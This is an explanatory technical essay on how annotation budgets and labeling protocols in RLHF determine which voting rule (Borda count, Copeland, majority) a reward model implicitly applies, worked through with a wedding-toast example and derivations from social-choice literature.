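# How Annotation Budgets and Labeling Protocols Set the Voting Rule in Reward Models

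## How preference labels become a reward, and what a voting rule is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. To build one, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better, and developers fit the model to many thousands of these records. Developers then use the reward model to train language models for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks that a computer can check.

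Annotators often disagree about which response is better, but a reward model gives each response only one score, so it has to combine conflicting preferences. A procedure for turning conflicting preferences into one result is called a voting rule. People have studied voting rules for more than two centuries, mostly for elections. A fitted reward model also applies a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

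### From a label to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Given a post, such as a 20-year-old's request for tips before his first date, an annotator picked the better of two summaries, each written by a language model or the original poster. That choice is the label. The training data includes the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary, but not the annotator's identity or reasons.

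To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model that could already summarize and added a final layer that outputs a single number. The network scores both summaries. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, then converts the two scores into a predicted probability that an annotator picks the first response over the second:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

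Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. When one response leads by 1 point, the model predicts that it is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a 2-point lead, about 88%. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the difference between the scores.

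The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly the prediction missed. For one label it is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen summary scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen summary scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset, so each label pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The push is stronger when the rejected response had the higher score.

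The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point of this process, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where r is its score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Small score gaps can therefore have large effects. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores are 0.4 apart, the higher-scoring one ends up about 1.5 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 55 times as likely at β = 10.

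Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the same labels with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

### Why disagreement turns a score into a decision

Suppose 60% of annotators pick response A over response B. The usual interpretation, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out, is that each response has some underlying value, and a randomly drawn annotator picks the more valuable one more often, but not always. The choices of the other 40% are then noise around a shared truth, and fitting scores is ordinary estimation, like averaging repeated measurements of the same table.

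That reading suits some prompts better than others. Lambert contrasts a question about who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two chatbots each wrote him a poem, and no fact settles which is better. If 40% of readers prefer the second poem, many of them may have different taste. But their labels look the same as labels from people who made a mistake, so the loss treats both the same way.

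Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. The annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Stiennon and colleagues found the same rate among the researchers on their summarization project. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. These figures mix carelessness, close calls and real differences in values, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement needs a vote.

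Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but never reaches the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but harms the students who need the money. No one labeled carelessly, but the majority outvoted the minority, and the reward model could not score responses differently for the two groups because it had no input for a user's income.

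The vote is simple with only two responses, since the one that more people prefer gets the higher score, but a third response makes it harder.

### The running example

Suppose a user asks for a short wedding toast, and there are three candidate responses. Response A teases the groom, B is warm and conventional, and C is B with clumsier wording. Sixty percent of the annotators enjoy the teasing and rank A over B over C. The other 40% think teasing has no place at a wedding and rank B over C over A.

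From these rankings we can read off the win probability of each pair, meaning the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other:

- A over B: 0.6
- A over C: 0.6
- B over C: 1.0

Any set of three scores will mispredict at least one of these pairs. For the Bradley-Terry formula to predict 0.6 for A over both B and C, A's score must be about 0.41 above each of theirs. B and C would then have equal scores, which predicts an even split between them, yet every annotator prefers B to C. The choice of which errors to accept can determine which response scores highest, so it acts as a voting rule.

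### Counting the same votes in different ways

Many political elections use plurality voting. Each annotator names a favorite, and the response with the most votes wins. A gets 60%, B gets 40% and C gets nothing.

The Copeland rule compares every pair of responses by majority vote and ranks the responses by how many of these contests they win. A beats both B and C, so it has two wins, and B has one, over C. The margin of victory doesn't matter, so B's unanimous win over C counts the same as A's 60–40 win over B.

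A response that wins all its head-to-head contests is called a Condorcet winner. In the running example, that is A. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. If a third of annotators rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so every response loses a contest, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

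The Borda count, after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, keeps the margins. It ranks each response by its average win probability against the others:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

B wins. The version in most voting textbooks uses points, and it gives the same order. With three candidates, each voter awards 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and 0 to a last. A then averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, while C gets 0.4. Halve these and the win-probability figures come back. (The averages above give every rival equal weight. If annotators see some pairs far more often than others, the weights change.)

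In score voting, annotators grade each response instead of ranking them, and the response with the highest average wins. The rankings in the running example don't determine the winner, because they leave out how much people care. Suppose the 60% grade A, B and C at 5, 4 and 2 out of 5, and the 40% grade them at 1, 5 and 4. B averages 4.4 and beats A's 3.4. Now suppose the 60% find B dull and give 5, 2 and 1, while the 40% mind the teasing only a little and give 3, 5 and 4. A averages 4.2 and beats B's 3.2. Both sets of grades fit the same rankings. C can't win under any grades that fit them, because everyone ranks it below B.

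| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (share of first places) | 60% | 40% | 0% | A |
| Copeland (majority contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda (average win probability) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| Score voting (average rating) | depends on ratings | depends on ratings | always below B | A or B |

### Two defensible winners

These methods give different results even though each counts correctly. A is the first choice of most annotators, so it would win a majority vote against either alternative. Someone who believes in majority rule will find it odd to train a chatbot on B when 60% of the annotators wanted something else.

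Everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise, a broadly acceptable response that no group strongly objects to. They also repeat the classic complaint that such a rule can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate, and both descriptions fit the wedding toast.

Another weakness in B's case is that its lead comes entirely from always beating C, a response that nobody would choose. Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 under Borda as well. A defender of B can reply that C's presence is informative, because the 40% rank even this clumsy toast above A, which suggests that they dislike A quite a lot. That may be true, but as the two sets of grades showed, we can't confirm it from a ranking.

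The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute back to Borda and Condorcet and finds good arguments on each side. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, treats the choice of method as a value judgment because the same votes can produce different winners under different methods.

Training a reward model also differs from holding an election, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the main differences. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. A language model can write endlessly many responses, each annotator sees a tiny fraction of them, and nothing guarantees which annotators judge which responses. A reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen, while an election only has to name a winner. The voting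 rules therefore describe what happens on one prompt with plenty of labels, and real training approximates that at best. These differences also give developers more ways to change the result, since they choose which pairs to show, to whom, and how often.

### Which winner, and who decided

With the Bradley-Terry loss and pooled individual labels, the winner is B. The best-fitting scores rank responses by Borda count, an established result cited in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Several recent papers therefore treat the training objective as the source of the voting rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat the loss function as defining the rule, and they design other losses that match other rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every method of learning from preferences.

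The voting rule also depends on how the labels are prepared. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the separate judgments on a pair with one majority label, then fit the same Bradley-Terry loss. This changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule. In the wedding example, the winner changes from B to A even though the annotators, their opinions and the loss stay the same.

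A step like that can look routine, and the budget often decides it. Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of about 40 contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts they judged. They also wrote that most comparisons got a label from only one contractor each, "for cost reasons", and that following the average annotator may be the wrong choice where people disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns more generally that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimizes "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences." For any reward model, it therefore matters whether the labeling protocol leads to A or to B, and whether anyone chose that outcome or it followed from the budget.

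## Why pooled single labels give the Borda count

The two-step proof that the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count assumes unlimited labels, a freely chosen score for each response, and one fixed way of drawing the pairs. Real training violates all three assumptions, and a violation can change which response ranks first.

### The proof

Take a single prompt. For each comparison, a developer draws two responses independently, picking response y with probability q(y), and asks one randomly chosen annotator which is better. The shares q therefore set the comparison distribution, meaning how often annotators see each pair. (If both draws give the same response, count it as half a win for each side.)

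Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the win probability of y over z. One label records only one person's choice, but with unlimited data the labels on each pair average out to this probability. The total loss is a sum over labels, so it depends on nothing else about them, and in particular not on who preferred what. Per comparison, it averages

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

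The first step is to find the condition that holds at the minimum. There, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss flat, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. Response y meets each opponent z in two terms of the sum, once as winner and once as loser. Write σ for σ(r(y) − r(z)) and P for P(y ≻ z). Leaving out the common factor q(y)q(z), the winning term contributes P(σ − 1) to the derivative and the losing term contributes (1 − P)σ. Together they make σ − P, so at the minimum

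$$\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z q(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is y's Borda count, with each opponent weighted by how often it comes up. The left-hand side is the average win probability that the fitted scores predict for y, with the same weights. The best fit makes the two sides equal for every response, although it can still mispredict individual pairs.

The second step uses monotonicity. Define $f(t) = \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$, so that the condition becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)). Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, and f is the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, which proves the theorem.

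If annotators see the three toasts equally often, and we set A's score to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fit is poor pair by pair:

| Pair | Actual win probability | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 points, and the first is on the wrong side of 50%. But the averages are still 60% for A and 70% for B.

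If a response wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so no finite scores minimize it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a minimum and, when all pairs are equally common, leaves the ranking unchanged.

Ernst Zermelo derived the first-order condition in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Halpern and colleagues report that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957. All the early versions assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption the link to voting hardly matters, because a response with a higher underlying value is more likely to beat any given opponent, so Borda and Copeland give the same order. In 2009 Anderson and colleagues stated the condition as a result about Borda voting, in nearly the form above. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought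 that result to RLHF in 2023 and applied it to annotators who disagree, whose win probabilities may not fit any set of scores.

They also concluded that annotators can gain by misreporting. Suppose the 60% who like the teasing toast falsely say they prefer C to B. B's win probability over C drops from 1.0 to 0.4, which cuts B's Borda count from 0.7 to 0.4. C rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6.

### The choice of responses

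The Borda count is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents turn up. In the running example, A and B do as follows against each possible draw:

| Opponent drawn | A's win probability | B's win probability | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

If C makes up a share c of the sampled responses, A wins when 0.1 × (1 − c) is greater than 0.4 × c, or when c is below 20%. With equal sampling, C's share is a third and B wins. If the developer samples A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, A wins by 0.555 to 0.505.

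The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. A developer could cause the switch just by upgrading the language model that writes the candidate toasts, if the new model rarely produces anything as clumsy as C. Sampling all responses equally often isn't neutral either, because the result then depends on which responses are on the list.

### Uneven numbers of labels

The proof also assumes that pair frequencies follow from the shares q. A developer might collect many labels on some pairs and few on others, for reasons unrelated to how common the responses are. With three responses, the theorem still holds, because every set of positive counts matches some choice of q. But uneven counts can change the winner. In the running example, A wins if annotators judge B against C less than a third as often as each of the other two pairs.

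With four or more responses, there may be no q that matches the counts. In that case, the first step of the proof still holds, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. But the second step fails because each response has its own mix of opponents and therefore its own version of f. The scores still come from a well-defined fit, but the Borda count no longer describes their order.

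In 2020 Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked whether such fits agree with majorities. They were motivated partly by an earlier project that pooled crowd workers' judgments about which kidney patients should get a transplant and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to them. In their main example, a beats b by 3 labels to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. Majorities rank the three a, b, c. The Bradley-Terry fit scores a at 0, b at about 0.32 and c at about −1.26, so b comes first. They regard this as a trade-off rather than a defect, since the fit reflects one strong preference but overrides a weak majority elsewhere.

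This result does not seem to depend strongly on the unequal counts, although Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that it does. If all three pairs had equally many labels and the same win shares, b would average about 0.65 against a's 0.60 and still come first. In the toasts example, a majority also loses under equal counts.

Noothigattu and colleagues sampled three-response datasets at random, with every combination of majority sizes equally likely, and found that Bradley-Terry departs from the majority order in 16.6% of them. The Borda theorem with equal counts gives almost the same figure. Let the majorities be 0.5 + u for a over b, 0.5 + v for a over c, and 0.5 + w for b over c. Then b overtakes a when w is greater than 2u + v, and c overtakes b when u is greater than v + 2w. Each condition covers one twelfth of the possibilities, for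 a total of one sixth. Real prompts don't have uniformly random majorities, so the figure doesn't measure how often reward models overrule majorities in practice. It does show that they can do so even when counts are equal. Uneven counts can make the problem worse or, as with the toasts, remove it.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that when scores are free parameters, an extra label for a over b can never lower a's score or raise b's relative to any other response. An honest label therefore can't shift the scores of its own pair against the annotator's preference, although a dishonest label on another pair may still help the annotator, as the misreporting example showed.

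### Near-duplicates

Language models tend to repeat the same few answers in slightly different words, and the Borda count is sensitive to how many versions of an answer a dataset contains. Halpern and colleagues point out that this number reflects how developers sampled and filtered responses as much as what people want.

Suppose the candidates are A, B, C and three paraphrases of B that everyone likes exactly as much as B. C is now one of six responses, or about 17% of them, and A wins. The copies make B lose because they reduce the share of C, the weak opponent that gave B its lead. Extra copies of C would help B.

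Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method has this weakness and proposed a fix. They require that adding a response very similar to an existing one barely change any existing score, and that the two similar responses get nearly the same score. Their counterexample has three groups of annotators, 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, whose preferences form a cycle. Summing win probabilities gives response a 1.59, b 1.50 and c 1.41. When they add an exact copy of c, b overtakes a, with 2.14 to 2.04.

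Their fix weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Each response is a point in that space, given for instance by its embedding, a language model's numerical representation of the text. A response's weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies therefore split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In a two-dimensional illustration, a response in one corner of a square has weight 0.375. Adding a near-copy next to it gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two responses' weights fall only slightly.

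Each comparison of y with z then counts in the loss in proportion to w(y)w(z). Apart from the penalty on large scores, this is the loss from the proof with w in place of q. The result is therefore again a Borda count, but with opponents weighted by the space they represent instead of by how often they appear. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighted method passes their test, provided each annotator values similar responses similarly.

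That condition does not cover cases like the wedding toasts, where an embedding might place B and C close together because only their wording differs, even though every annotator prefers B to C. The embedding then determines whether C gets more or less than 20% of the weight, and so whether B or A wins. More generally, Halpern and colleagues note that the method removes the need to find duplicates but leaves developers to decide which responses count as close.

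Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test on one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored answers about romance highest when trained on the original dataset, but scored answers about art highest when near-duplicates were added. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores on both datasets. The researchers chose this setup to bring out the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

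### Scores that share parameters

The analysis so far assumes that training can set each response's score separately. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, which lets it score new responses but also means that changing one score changes others.

With free scores, the fit always respects unanimity under the conditions of the theorem. If every annotator prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as z against every opponent and has the higher Borda count. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail when scores share parameters. They studied linear rewards, where each response's score is a weighted sum of a fixed list of numbers, called features. This corresponds to training only a final layer on top of a frozen language model.

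Their construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. With the numbers that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses to simulate it, it looks like this:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to 60% of annotators | Value to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| X′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Y′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
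| Z′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The larger group values a response at the sum of its features. The smaller group cares only about feature 1 and wants less of it. The groups disagree about every pair except Z and Z′, where everyone prefers Z′.

If annotators always choose the response they value more, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts a weight of about 0.26 on feature 1 and 0.02 on feature 2. Z then scores 0 and Z′ scores about −0.002, so the fit ranks Z′ below Z even though every annotator prefers Z′.

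This happens because the other pairs dominate the loss. Twelve pairs compare an X with a Y, an X with a Z, or a Y with a Z, and each splits 60–40. The best fit for these twelve places the X responses one modest step above the Y responses, and the Y responses one step above the Z responses. Feature 1 alone does this almost perfectly, so feature 2 gets almost no weight. To rank Z′ above Z, feature 2 would need more than half the weight of feature 1, which would worsen the fit on the twelve pairs. It would also barely improve the fit on Z and Z′, because their features are so similar that their scores stay close together either way.

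*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares the reward model's weights to a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or whose responses have very different features, have the most influence on how the limited weight is divided among features. If a pair is rarely compared and its responses have similar features, the model can rank it incorrectly even when annotators agree unanimously.

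The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. One vector in the published proof is wrong, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that a correction restores the result. *Enforcing Axioms* extends the failure to more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer.

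Three things limit how much this should worry a developer. In the construction, the mistake is tiny because everyone finds Z and Z′ almost equally good. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely, although unanimity is more likely when the "voters" are a handful of written principles. Finally, developers often train the whole network rather than just the last layer, which gives the scores more freedom. The linear case is still relevant in practice. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear rewards to real preference data with separate labels for each annotator, and their alternative method broke unanimous or majority preferences 16.12% less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit.

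Their method first adds an individual correction to each response's linear score, seeking the smallest corrections that satisfy unanimity and, where possible, majorities. A new response has no correction, so they also penalize the linear part for each pair it gets wrong and deploy only that part. *Enforcing Axioms* changes the data instead. If the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often, a linear Bradley-Terry fit satisfies unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict majorities.

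As a remedy, Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a version of the Copeland rule. For first place, their procedure checks responses one at a time, starting with the one that wins the most majority contests, and picks the first that some set of feature weights can put on top while respecting every unanimous preference. It fills each later place the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed. Each check is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator's own ranking fits some set of feature weights, which guarantees that an acceptable ranking exists.

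In the table above, this procedure puts Z′ above Z, but it doesn't help the outvoted 40%. In the *Survey*'s simulation with plenty of labels, the top response under both methods is worth −2 to that group, the same as X. For the wedding toasts, the procedure puts A first if the features allow the majority ranking. A developer who adopts it to protect unanimity therefore gives up the Borda winner.

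The procedure also needs data showing which response the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, and one label per pair shows neither. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both by sampling annotators, or predicting each annotator's full ranking from a few of their choices. Either way, the developer has to collect more labels on each pair or keep track of who gave which label.

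## How many annotators judge each pair

Suppose a developer pays five annotators to compare toast A with toast B, and three of them pick A. The developer can put all five labels into the training data, replace them with one majority label for A, or drop the pair because the annotators were too divided. Each treatment leads to a different voting rule, and in the running example the winner can change. (The toast calculations in this section are original derivations, not published results, though they rest on published theorems.)

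### Keeping every label

If every pair gets five labels and the developer keeps them all, the average loss on each pair is five times what it was with one label. Multiplying the whole loss by five doesn't change which rewards minimize it, so the rule is still the Borda count, and B still wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

The extra labels do reduce noise. With one label, the recorded share of annotators who prefer A over B is either 0 or 1. With five, it is typically within about 0.2 of the true share, 0.6.

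A developer can also store the five labels as a single record with a target of 0.6, the vote share, and get the same rule. Likewise, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) proves that for image classifiers, drawing one vote at random in each pass through the data has the same expected objective as training on the vote shares. When each image had only a few votes, training on one vote at a time worked better, so the format can affect the quality of the fit even though it doesn't change the target.

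### Replacing the labels with a majority label

Let p be the win probability of one response over another, and ask three independently drawn annotators. The response wins their majority if all three pick it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

$$M_3(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For any odd number m of annotators, the same reasoning gives

$$M_m(p) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

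For A against B, p is 0.6 and M₃ is 0.648, so a majority of three favors A more often than a single annotator does. Larger groups favor A more often still. If all annotators prefer the same response, the majority favors it with probability 1 whatever the group size.

Now suppose many separate groups of m annotators each contribute one majority label on every pair. Training averages over the groups, so the Borda theorem applies with $M_m(p)$ in place of p:

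| Annotators per pair | Chance that the majority picks A over B | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.159 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.577 | 0.077 |
| Very many | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The winner changes from B to A between three and five annotators. In the last row, each response's score is the share of majority contests it wins, which is the Copeland rule. Majority labels from small groups give a rule between Borda and Copeland, a Borda count computed on exaggerated margins.

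The switch happens when $M_m(p)$ passes two thirds. With one annotator per pair, A needs support from 66.7% of the population to win. With three it needs about 61.3%, and with five about 59.1%, so the example's 60% is enough with five annotators but not with three. If 65% of annotators liked the teasing toast, A would need only three per pair to come first, and if 55% did, it would need nineteen.

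An even number of annotators can split equally. If a coin flip settles the splits, the majority of two picks A with probability p² + p(1 − p), which equals p, the probability that a single annotator picks A. The second annotator therefore doubles the cost without changing the rule. Likewise, four annotators give the same result as three. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has two crowdworkers and two screened experts on each pair. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagree on 50.1% of the items, so a tie-breaking convention decides the experts' "majority" about half the time. A convention that always favors the same response position wouldn't be neutral, since one position in MultiPref wins 1.78 times as often as the other.

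Majority labels also discard information. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) analyzes logistic regression, the statistical method behind the Bradley-Terry loss, when several people label each example. Training on the majority of m labels takes about √m times as much data as training on every label to reach the same accuracy. Labels are most informative about the size of a preference when opinion is almost evenly split. As m grows, the majority becomes nearly certain on all but the closest examples, so fewer examples carry that information. This result assumes that all annotators are noisy observers of one shared truth, so there are no conflicting preferences for a voting rule to resolve.

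The same analysis shows that a model trained on majority labels learns the probability that a majority picks a response, instead of the probability that one person does. This inflates the score gaps. If A and B were the only two responses, single labels would put A ahead by 0.41, majorities of three by 0.61 and majorities of five by 0.77. If both responses start out equally likely, reinforcement learning with β = 10 would make A about 58 times as likely as B with single labels, and about 450 times as likely with majorities of three. A developer who adopts majority labels without adjusting β therefore trains the language model to produce the less popular answer much less often.

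### Keeping only the pairs with agreement

The third treatment is to discard pairs with low agreement, which looks like quality control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in a model answer on how to build a reward model, recommends three annotators per pair and a minimum agreement of 70%. Agreement among three annotators is either 67% or 100%, so this threshold requires unanimity. With five annotators, it would accept a 4–1 split.

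Three annotators agree about A and B with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. The filter therefore keeps 28% of the A–B pairs, 28% of the A–C pairs, and every B–C pair. Annotators prefer A in 0.216 / 0.28, or about 77%, of the surviving A–B pairs, so a 60–40 disagreement looks like a fairly strong preference.

The exaggerated margins help A, but the filter also helps B by making B–C comparisons, which B always wins, 3.6 times as common as either of the other two kinds. Because the counts are uneven, we have to solve for the best-fitting scores directly. With A at 0, they are about −0.33 for B and −3.2 for C, so A wins. If the developer collected extra pairs until all three kinds were equally common after filtering, A's lead over B would grow to about 0.53.

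Filtering thus favors majorities, much as majority labels do. It also hides disagreement, because the annotators are unanimous on every pair left in the filtered dataset, so someone inspecting it can't tell that 40% of them disliked the winner.

Test sets can have the same problem. For the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (2025), which tests reward models on text, images and other media, three computer science PhD students labeled every pair. The researchers dropped 23% of the items for invalid criteria and then another 15% for conflicting preferences. High accuracy on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of how a reward model handles pairs that divide people.

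Annotators may disagree because two responses are nearly equal in quality or because they want different things, and filtering out disagreement removes both kinds of pair. Some evidence suggests that the first kind is worth keeping. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They then chose one pair per prompt for labeling, either at random or by the gap between the model's own ratings of the two responses. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest gaps worked worst. But the labels came from a fixed reward model instead of multiple annotators, so the experiment doesn't show whether pairs that divide annotators because they want different things are also useful for training.

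### One label on every pair

Most developers who want to save money buy one label per pair, so they don't face these choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly discards three of MultiPref's four labels on each training pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that having only one annotator judge each pair explains why RLHF works well despite the theorems against it. They assume that each pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, that the annotator may differ from pair to pair, and that the labels may form a cycle. They then prove that a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score, and that if the recorded comparisons form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

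This result follows from the Borda theorem, although the two seem to contradict each other and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites them in consecutive sentences without reconciling them. With one label per pair, each recorded share is 0 or 1, so the data contain no margins. A response's Borda count is then the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, which is also its Copeland score.

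The apparent conflict comes from treating two different groups of voters as one. In the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, the voters are the recorded labels, one per pair, so each majority is a single label. The Borda theorem is usually read as a statement about the whole population of annotators. A fitted reward model can therefore agree with every recorded majority and still go against what most people want.

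The toasts show how often this happens. Draw a fresh annotator for each of the three pairs. B always beats C, so only the two labels involving A vary:

- A beats both B and C with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and A comes first.
- A loses to B with probability 40%, and B comes first whatever happens between A and C.
- A beats B but loses to C with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. The labels form a cycle, and the fit gives all three toasts the same score.

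A is the population's Condorcet winner, yet it comes first in barely a third of the draws. In the draws that produce a cycle, B and C tie even though every annotator prefers B to C. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and prove that the one-label protocol does not guarantee that unanimous preferences will be respected or that a response most people rank first will win.

They also study what happens when several people judge each pair. Their proposal, which they call Copeland RLHF, is to replace the labels with a majority label before fitting, and they prove that the scores then rank responses by the number of majority contests won. This rule does respect unanimity and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Again the guarantee covers the people who gave the labels. If each pair gets its own small group, the labels can still misrepresent the population:

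| Annotators behind each label | A comes first | B comes first | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% |

To put A first in 90% of draws, a developer would need about 65 annotators on each pair.

Xiao and colleagues call current practice's agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because it results from cost limits that keep each comparison to one annotator. They warn that a developer who later buys more labels and simply pools them would lose this agreement. They also describe the need for many more annotators as the main limitation of their method. The warning about pooling is correct for a single prompt with a freely chosen score for each response, but real reward models already pool labels because they learn from many prompts at once.

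### Pooling across similar prompts

A training set might contain a thousand requests for wedding toasts, each with its own teasing, conventional and clumsy response and one label on each pair. For about 600 of the requests, the annotator prefers the teasing toast to the conventional one. If the reward model had a separate score for every response to every prompt, it could fit each prompt's labels separately. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues would then apply to each prompt individually, with the mixture of outcomes in the first row of the table.

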